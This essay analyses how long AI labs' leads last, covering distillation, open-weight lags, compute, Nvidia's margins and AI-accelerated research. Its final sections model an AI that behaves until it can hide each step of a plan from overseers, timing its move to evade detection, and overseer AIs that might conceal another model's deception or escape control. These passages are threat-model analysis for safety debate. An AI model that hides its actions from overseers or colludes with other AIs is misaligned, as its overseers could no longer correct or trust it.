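Researchers who move between labs can supply some of what papers omit. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, who became chief scientist of Meta's new AI lab. Meta already had plenty of computing power, so it was presumably paying for knowledge. Someone who has worked on a successful model knows which approaches failed and which problems to expect. But new employees can't legally bring their old employer's code or data, and their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave.

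Sometimes a rival learns only that something is possible, as when OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Even without the method, such news can change an investment decision. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $500 million if it worked. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected return is $50 million, half the cost. If a rival's success raises the chance to 60 per cent, the expected return is $300 million. In his chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined a company's board spending $100 million on scaling up an AI after an exciting result. If the result is public, rival boards can make the same decision. They still need the money, the chips and the skill to work out the method, so the news mostly helps labs that were already strong.

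Rivals can gain much more from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In the original version of its paper on R1, DeepSeek describes giving a model with 32 billion parameters large-scale reinforcement learning, after which it solved 47 per cent of the AIME maths problems. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without any reinforcement learning, and it solved 72.6 per cent. For a small model, learning from R1's examples worked far better than repeating the process that had produced R1.

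DeepSeek was copying its own model, R1, and had full access to its reasoning. A rival that sees only final answers or summaries has less to learn from, and it is still disputed whether DeepSeek had learned from the answers of OpenAI's models. Distillation also works only if the rival can query the stronger model. It can bring the rival's model close to the stronger one's level, but it doesn't show the rival how to build the next, more capable model.

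The small model in that experiment came from Alibaba, which had released its weights (the trained parameters). DeepSeek therefore started from the result of a long training run that it hadn't paid for. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes such releases from fully open source ones, which include the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full data recipe.

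A rival that has a model's weights can run the model, study it and train it further, but can't easily make a better one from scratch. Running it also takes hardware. A trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would need thirteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold it. Because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their best models, open weights mostly help followers catch up with each other.

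### How far behind the followers are

Leads between the top closed labs have mostly lasted weeks or a few months. Google's 21 January 2025 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came within half a question of o1's AIME score, 131 days after OpenAI announced it. In November 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tied on an index of many benchmarks, although Anthropic's did better on realistic work. The order changes so often that a single figure for the lead between these companies would soon be out of date.

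The gap between closed and open-weight models is easier to follow. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index designed for comparing models over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

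The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because the best open score stayed the same. Lags measured at launch are therefore lower than the average lag over time. By Raschka's count, the lag at launch was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo on 1 December 2026.

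Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI uses its own index of overall capability, while Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| What is compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
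|---|---|---|
| Overall index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Overall index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

Mozilla calculated its 4.4-month lag from a difference in ability. Closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length of task that closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 1.74-fold increase takes 4.4 months. If closed models were improving twice as fast, the same difference in ability would be a lag of only 2.2 months, so a short lag can still mean a large gap in ability when models are improving quickly.

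The gap has not been closing steadily. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, compared with four since January 2026. Dborin forecast in *Prediction* that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind.

### Why benchmarks can understate the gap

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to doubt all the shorter figures. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model for a well-known test without improving it much at anything else. Followers may gain more from this than leaders, because a follower knows exactly which scores it has to match.

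The choice of tests can also change the measured lag a great deal. Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B is counted from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released its closed model GPT-4o. Using different tests, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models caught up with GPT-4o only in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, which is a lag of more than seven months.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. He notes elsewhere on Interconnects that closed labs also keep making new kinds of valuable work possible. A lead in that work doesn't show up in any index until somebody writes a good test for it. The measured lag is therefore mostly on tasks people already knew how to measure, while Yudkowsky's concern was about a task few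 had tried.

The true lag could also be longer or shorter than the gap between release dates, because either lab may have reached its score privately before release.

### Computing power or private methods?

Learning the leader's methods lets a rival catch up if labs differ mainly in their methods, but it won't be enough if they differ mainly in computing power. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the two, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

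The study combined each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with an estimate of the computing power used to train it. It divided the differences in scores among computing power, progress shared by the whole field, each company's lasting advantage, and factors specific to the individual model. A tenfold increase in computing power multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, after a correction for guessing.

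Computing power explained most of the progress at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of the data, scored 30.2 per cent after the correction, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end, scored 84.6. Training computing power had grown about 5,000-fold in between. Mertens and colleagues measured the improvement in log-odds, a scale on which the contributions add up:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
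|---|---|
| More computing power | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the whole field | +0.7 |
| Differences between the companies | +0.3 |
| Differences between the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. Computing power contributed more than the whole improvement because GPT-4.5 used it inefficiently by OpenAI's own standards. Mertens and colleagues estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier comes from computing power. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to chips.

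But this figure describes how the best model improved over two years. It doesn't explain why one leading lab is ahead of another with as many chips. Across their samples, differences between companies explained between 14 and 34 per cent of the variation in scores. The estimates for particular closed labs are also very uncertain. Their results imply that OpenAI got about ten times as much from its computing power as small developers did, but the 95 per cent range runs from about a fifth as much to several hundred times as much. The estimate for Anthropic is similar. The data are therefore compatible with either company having a very large private advantage or none at all.

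The study also leaves out reasoning models, and some of its figures for closed models' computing power are outside estimates. Excluding the models with estimated figures didn't change the main result. Even within one company, after allowing for the date, one model could use computing power 41 times as efficiently as another. A lab may not be able to repeat its own best results reliably, which would make them hard for a rival to copy too.

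Well below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with shared progress and private methods contributing about equally. Lambert had expected the closed labs' advantage in computing power to widen their lead over open models, particularly from the second half of 2025, and was surprised that it didn't. The falling requirement helps explain why. A follower can use what people have learned since, so it needs far less computing power to reach last year's level than the leader did, although setting a new record still takes the extra chips.

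### What makes leads longer

Labs can slow copying by publishing less. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the mixture of data used to train it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing competition and safety. Rivals then have to work out the details themselves, as DeepSeek did with o1, but they still know that the model exists and what it can do.

Keeping the model inside the company protects a lead much better, because nobody outside can train on its answers, download its weights or be sure that it works. News can get out only through staff, partners and rumours, so the real lead is longer than the public one, as it probably was with o1. But a company that holds a model back for six months gives up six months of sales. That is a strong reason not to wait, though a weaker one if the model is more valuable for the company's own use than for sale.

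In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also made their released models harder to distil. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that this had slowed Chinese developers. One of them, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards. If that is right, Z.AI had relied a good deal on distillation to stay close to the leaders.

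The US government has also restricted Chinese labs' access to computing power. The Business Times reports that, since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences when data centres abroad use advanced American chips to supply Chinese firms with a lot of computing power. Chinese labs had used such data centres to run their work on Nvidia chips without importing them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and the American labs as clamping down at the same time on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on.

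According to The Business Times' unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. An extra six months between releases could add less than six months to the average lag behind the best closed model. Suppose each Moonshot model is two months behind at launch, about what Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and no other lab releases a better open model in between. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from two months to eight before each new model, and average five. With a release every year, it would grow from two months to fourteen and average eight, so the average would be three months longer and the maximum six months longer. With less computing power, each model would probably also start further behind.

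Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a lag of up to nine months. All these figures are expectations, and companies hurt by a rule have an interest in stressing the damage. The rule also requires licences rather than banning access, so Moonshot may not lose all access. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, better methods may make up for some of the missing chips.

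User feedback may also make leads last longer. Lambert thinks closed labs could pull ahead by continuously training their models on it. A rival can copy the training method from a paper, but to get the same feedback it would need a similar number of users doing similar work.

### Christiano's prediction about Nvidia

Christiano's prediction that Nvidia would lose its high markup is a useful test of how far copying can go. In 2021, he thought Google's TPU chips were already about as good as Nvidia's, or slightly worse. He expected the cost of computing power to fall over the following years as the markup shrank, and expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had lost the same bet the year before, when his shares in other chip companies rose 50 per cent and Nvidia's rose 70 per cent, but he said he liked the bet even more for the next year.

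Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product. Nvidia's was 64.8 per cent in the last quarter it had reported before the debate, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, and 74.8 per cent in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its prices therefore rose from about 2.8 times the direct cost of production to about four times, while quarterly revenue grew from $6.5 billion to $115.8 billion.

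Neither figure is close to the tenfold markup that Christiano assumed, but his number was for AI chips alone and these cover all of Nvidia. In 2021 nearly half of Nvidia's revenue came from chips for video games, which probably had lower margins. Data centres now bring in 93 per cent, so some of the rise may come from a change in what Nvidia sells. The markup on AI chips alone could even have fallen, though it clearly did not collapse. Christiano had offered to compare Nvidia's share price with that of TSMC, which makes its chips. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price had risen roughly eightfold since the chat and TSMC's about two and a half times.

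Nvidia has lost some ground by one measure. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of the world's AI computing power at about three-fifths. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), gives it about 90 per cent of the market for AI accelerators. The figures may differ partly because Google uses so many of its own chips, called TPUs, instead of selling them. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's share. The TPUs Google holds would then make up nearly a fifth of the total.

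Christiano was therefore right that a rival could build a comparable chip, and competition has recently grown. Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy* reports that Anthropic ordered $10 billion of Google's chips and then another $11 billion. About 150 companies are developing AI chips, according to 财联社. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 to 72 per cent in the next quarter, which would still be well above the 2021 level (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

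He wrongly expected a comparable chip to be enough. Nvidia also had software that programmers already knew, a new design almost every year and a large share of TSMC's most advanced production. Its rivals could see these advantages for years, and several had the money to compete. Demand also grew faster than anyone could build chips, which would have kept prices high even if Nvidia's technical lead had been small.

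An AI lab's model is easier to copy than Nvidia's business in one respect, because a rival can learn from the model's answers without building a factory. But the leading labs have long-term contracts for computing power, many users, and teams that have trained many models together. If the next big advance depends on these, a rival could understand it completely within weeks and still take years to match it.

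## Whether the argument survives when AI does the research

The crowded-field argument assumes that competing labs search at similar speeds. Until recently, a lab's speed depended mostly on its staff and chips, and a better model mainly brought in customers. If models can also do AI research, the lab with the best model makes its next discoveries sooner, and a small lead might grow by itself.

### Just below and just above the critical point

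In his 2018 essay, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor determines whether the reaction dies out or keeps growing. He thought a small change in an AI's design could have the same effect on self-improvement.

Suppose each improvement to an AI lets it find a further improvement worth k times as much. If k is 0.9, the improvements shrink until the process runs out, and their total value is ten times that of the first. If k is 0.99, the total is 100 times the value of the first. If k is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips.

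But how fast this happens also depends on how long each round takes. With k at 1.001, improvements double in size every 693 rounds. That is more than 13 years if a round takes a week, and less than 12 minutes if it takes a second. Fermi's pile doubled its output only about every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged seconds late. AI research has delays too, since labs need time to train and test new models.

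Christiano replied that he expected an AI able to make itself overwhelmingly powerful in a month to be built years before one that could do it in a day. He guessed that the time needed would halve each year. Somebody else can always train a slightly worse AI first, so several labs should have one. He expected AI to take over from human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, so progress would speed up from its existing pace.

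Yudkowsky agreed that the mediocre version would come first, but thought it might come only a month or an hour earlier. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is hardly any time by the standards of evolution. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about the first AI that could improve itself without any human help. Yudkowsky expected it to improve quickly from the start, while Christiano expected it to improve very slowly at first and then steadily faster.

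### Turning months into ability

If ability doubles every D months, a lab that is L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times the ability of its rival. With a doubling time of seven months, a four-month lead gives a lab about 1.5 times its rival's ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that pace, the same lead gives it about 2.2 times its rival's ability. To keep the ratio at 1.5, the rival would have to cut its lag to about two months.

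METR measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. At the current pace, a model four months behind would reach about 12.5 hours.

This doesn't measure power over events, because a model that can finish programming tasks twice as long can't necessarily persuade twice as many voters or design a weapon twice as destructive. The factor of 2.2 also means a smaller difference on any single task. If a model's chance of making a mistake that ruins the task is the same in every hour of work, then on tasks that the follower completes half the time, the leader would succeed 73 per cent of the time.

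The doubling time comes mostly from tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Two labs' models could therefore be far apart on METR's scale but equally poor at choosing what to research next.

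The factor of 2.2 is more reliable than the 27 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, which would put the factor for a four-month lead between about 2.0 and 2.4. The task lengths could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects both labs' models equally doesn't change the ratio between them.

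### The same lead during an acceleration

Christiano described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible as a series of doublings in AI's output. Each takes a year until AI takes over the research, and then they take six months, three months and so on. He thought this unlikely but coherent. If a rival follows the same path four months later, the leader's advantage grows like this:

| Months since AI took over the leader's research | Doublings since then | Leader's output compared with the rival's |
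|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 1 | 1.6 times |
| 9 | 2 | 2.2 times |
| 10.5 | 3 | 3.6 times |
| 11.25 | 4 | 6 times |
| 11.6 | 5 | 11 times |

The lead is four months in every row. A rival that tolerated this lead at the start might find it frightening a year later, even though nobody had made a surprising discovery and the rival was still four months behind. In reality, limits on chips and experiments would eventually end the series.

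### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the odds kept rising at the same rate, Claude would lead more than 90 per cent by February 2027, but the remaining work is probably harder to hand over.

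Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments that people had found difficult, so the result is weaker evidence about routine decisions.

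The amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that this increase could mean either that AI had sped up coding enormously but most of the extra code was worth little, or that it had sped up coding less and the code was more valuable. Other staff at METR disagree with his model. The Decoder reports that human review of the code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

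METR tried to measure the overall effect by sending staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

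The 26 per cent that Claude led can't explain all of that. If that share of the work had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. AI must also be speeding up the work that people lead, unless one of the estimates is wrong.

In 2021, Christiano described a milestone very similar to this, an AI that makes people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could say what the vertical axis on a graph of such progress would be. Yudkowsky's objection still partly applies, because METR used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Christiano was also referring to the whole field, while METR studied one company.

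Even so, AI that is moderately useful for AI research has arrived before AI that can do it alone, as Christiano expected, and people outside the labs have noticed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the result agrees with what both OpenAI and Anthropic have been reporting, so more than one lab probably has such AI. But a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months suggests that this mediocre stage may last months rather than the years Christiano expected.

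### Does the leader pull away?

AI that does research doesn't necessarily lengthen a lead in months. Suppose one lab is four months behind another, both have equal staff and chips, and each lab's speed depends only on how good its own model is. At each level, the follower gets the same help from its model that the leader got, so it speeds up in the same way and stays four months behind. The lead lengthens only if the leader has some further advantage at the same stage, and it shortens if the follower can copy the leader.

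The most likely further advantage is more chips. Gan's model of the race assumed that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so a lab with four times as many chips would do research only twice as fast. That is plausible while people do the research, because extra chips don't bring extra researchers. If AI does the research, four times as many chips can run four times as many AI researchers and experiments, and the lab might go nearly four times as fast. Competition would then do much less to keep leads short, unless several labs had similar numbers of chips.

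METR's figures are weak evidence that Anthropic could be pulling ahead. Its main statistical estimate was that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, but this fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If Anthropic had really been progressing at 1.9 times the old pace and everyone else at 1.4, it would have gained six months' worth of old-pace progress on them within a year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The rough tie between the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in November also counts against a widening gap, at least for released models.

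Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't. Those would be unshared advances, but outsiders can't tell how large they are.

A shortage of computing power could hold the leader back. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up research work but doesn't directly provide more chips or data, so doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the research work. If progress depends equally on research work and computing power, as the square root of each, doubling it takes four times the work. The 1.7-fold speed-up would then mean that AI had nearly tripled Anthropic's effective research work.

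Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, asks whether progress would keep accelerating even if computing power stayed fixed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) divides the process into three stages: a better model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a better model.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the supply of labour. Because computing power is scarce, a doubling of labour produces only half a doubling of research effort. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then produces one and a half doublings of ability. Multiplying the three numbers (1 × 0.5 × 1.5) gives 0.75, which is less than 1, so progress slows by about 11 per cent with each doubling of ability. If computing power were less of a constraint, and a doubling of labour produced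 0.8 of a doubling of research effort, the product would be 1.2 and progress would speed up by about 10 per cent with each doubling of ability.

There is a critical point here, as in Yudkowsky's comparison, but crossing it only changes progress from slowing gradually to speeding up gradually. The two cases look similar for a while and diverge widely only after many doublings. An abrupt change would need one of the three numbers to rise suddenly, for example because AI learned to get the same information from experiments that use far fewer resources.

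Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. They also rule out the strictest view of computing power, on which extra labour could never have doubled the pace, but a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. Some new methods may work only in larger models, as the transformer's growing advantage suggests. A lab would then have to wait for more chips, whatever ideas its AI had produced. In the revised version of his post, Davidson still describes the evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration as moderate and the evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research as strong.

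Others expect the acceleration to continue. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, now all think that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would prefer to the best human team, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a slowdown in September.

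These forecasts are mostly about how fast AI will progress, and labs could all progress quickly while staying close together. If computing power limits every lab, those with the most chips should remain close in capability. Otherwise, a lead of a few months could be a much larger advantage than it is today.

### When success is all or nothing

Even a small difference in ability can matter a lot if partial success is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that behaves until it can hide everything it does. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, and overseers will stop it if they notice any of them. An AI with a 95 per cent chance of hiding each step has a 0.6 per cent chance of completing the plan. At 99 per cent per step the chance is 37 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 90 per cent.

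The threshold becomes sharper because the AI chooses when to act. If it waits until it has a 90 per cent chance of getting away with the whole plan, its overseers see nothing unusual while its chance of hiding each step rises from 95 per cent to almost 99.9 per cent.

This doesn't automatically favour the leading lab. Suppose a 2.2-fold advantage means that the follower's AI fails 2.2 times as often as the leader's at each step. The gap between their chances of completing a plan of any length is then at most about 28 percentage points, with the leader at 52 per cent and the follower at 24. So at today's pace, a four-month lead would rarely separate near-certain success from near-certain failure. If ability doubled every month, the same lead would give a 16-fold advantage, and the leader could have an 83 per cent chance of success when the follower had 5.

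### Rivals and overseers with nearly equal systems

Christiano answered the worry about a decisive lead by arguing that other people would have nearly the same technology. If an AI could give its owner overwhelming military power, a rival could have built a slightly weaker one earlier, for less money, and gained a large advantage first. Overseers could also use a nearly equal AI to look for whatever the leading AI was hiding, so the leading AI would need more skill before it could expect to succeed.

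This works best in contests where a little less ability brings a little less success. A company with a slightly weaker model can still compete for most customers, and an army with slightly worse planning software can still defend itself. It works less well when one success is enough to win. If an attacker's AI finds 100 flaws in a computer system and the defender's AI finds and repairs 95 of them, the attacker can still get in through any of the other five.

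It also fails if the overseers' systems or information are out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review appeared on 5 November. If the length of task that the best models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months, it would have roughly doubled by then. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models even during its visit.

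A nearly equal system doesn't help much if its owner can't trust it. Labs train their models in similar ways, so an overseer's AI might overlook another model's deception or have its own reasons to conceal it. Yudkowsky complained that in Christiano's picture, every lab had an obedient version of the most powerful AI it could build. A cautious lab would limit a model it didn't trust, while a reckless lab, or an AI that had escaped control, would not. The gap between them could then be much larger than one would expect from their models' scores.
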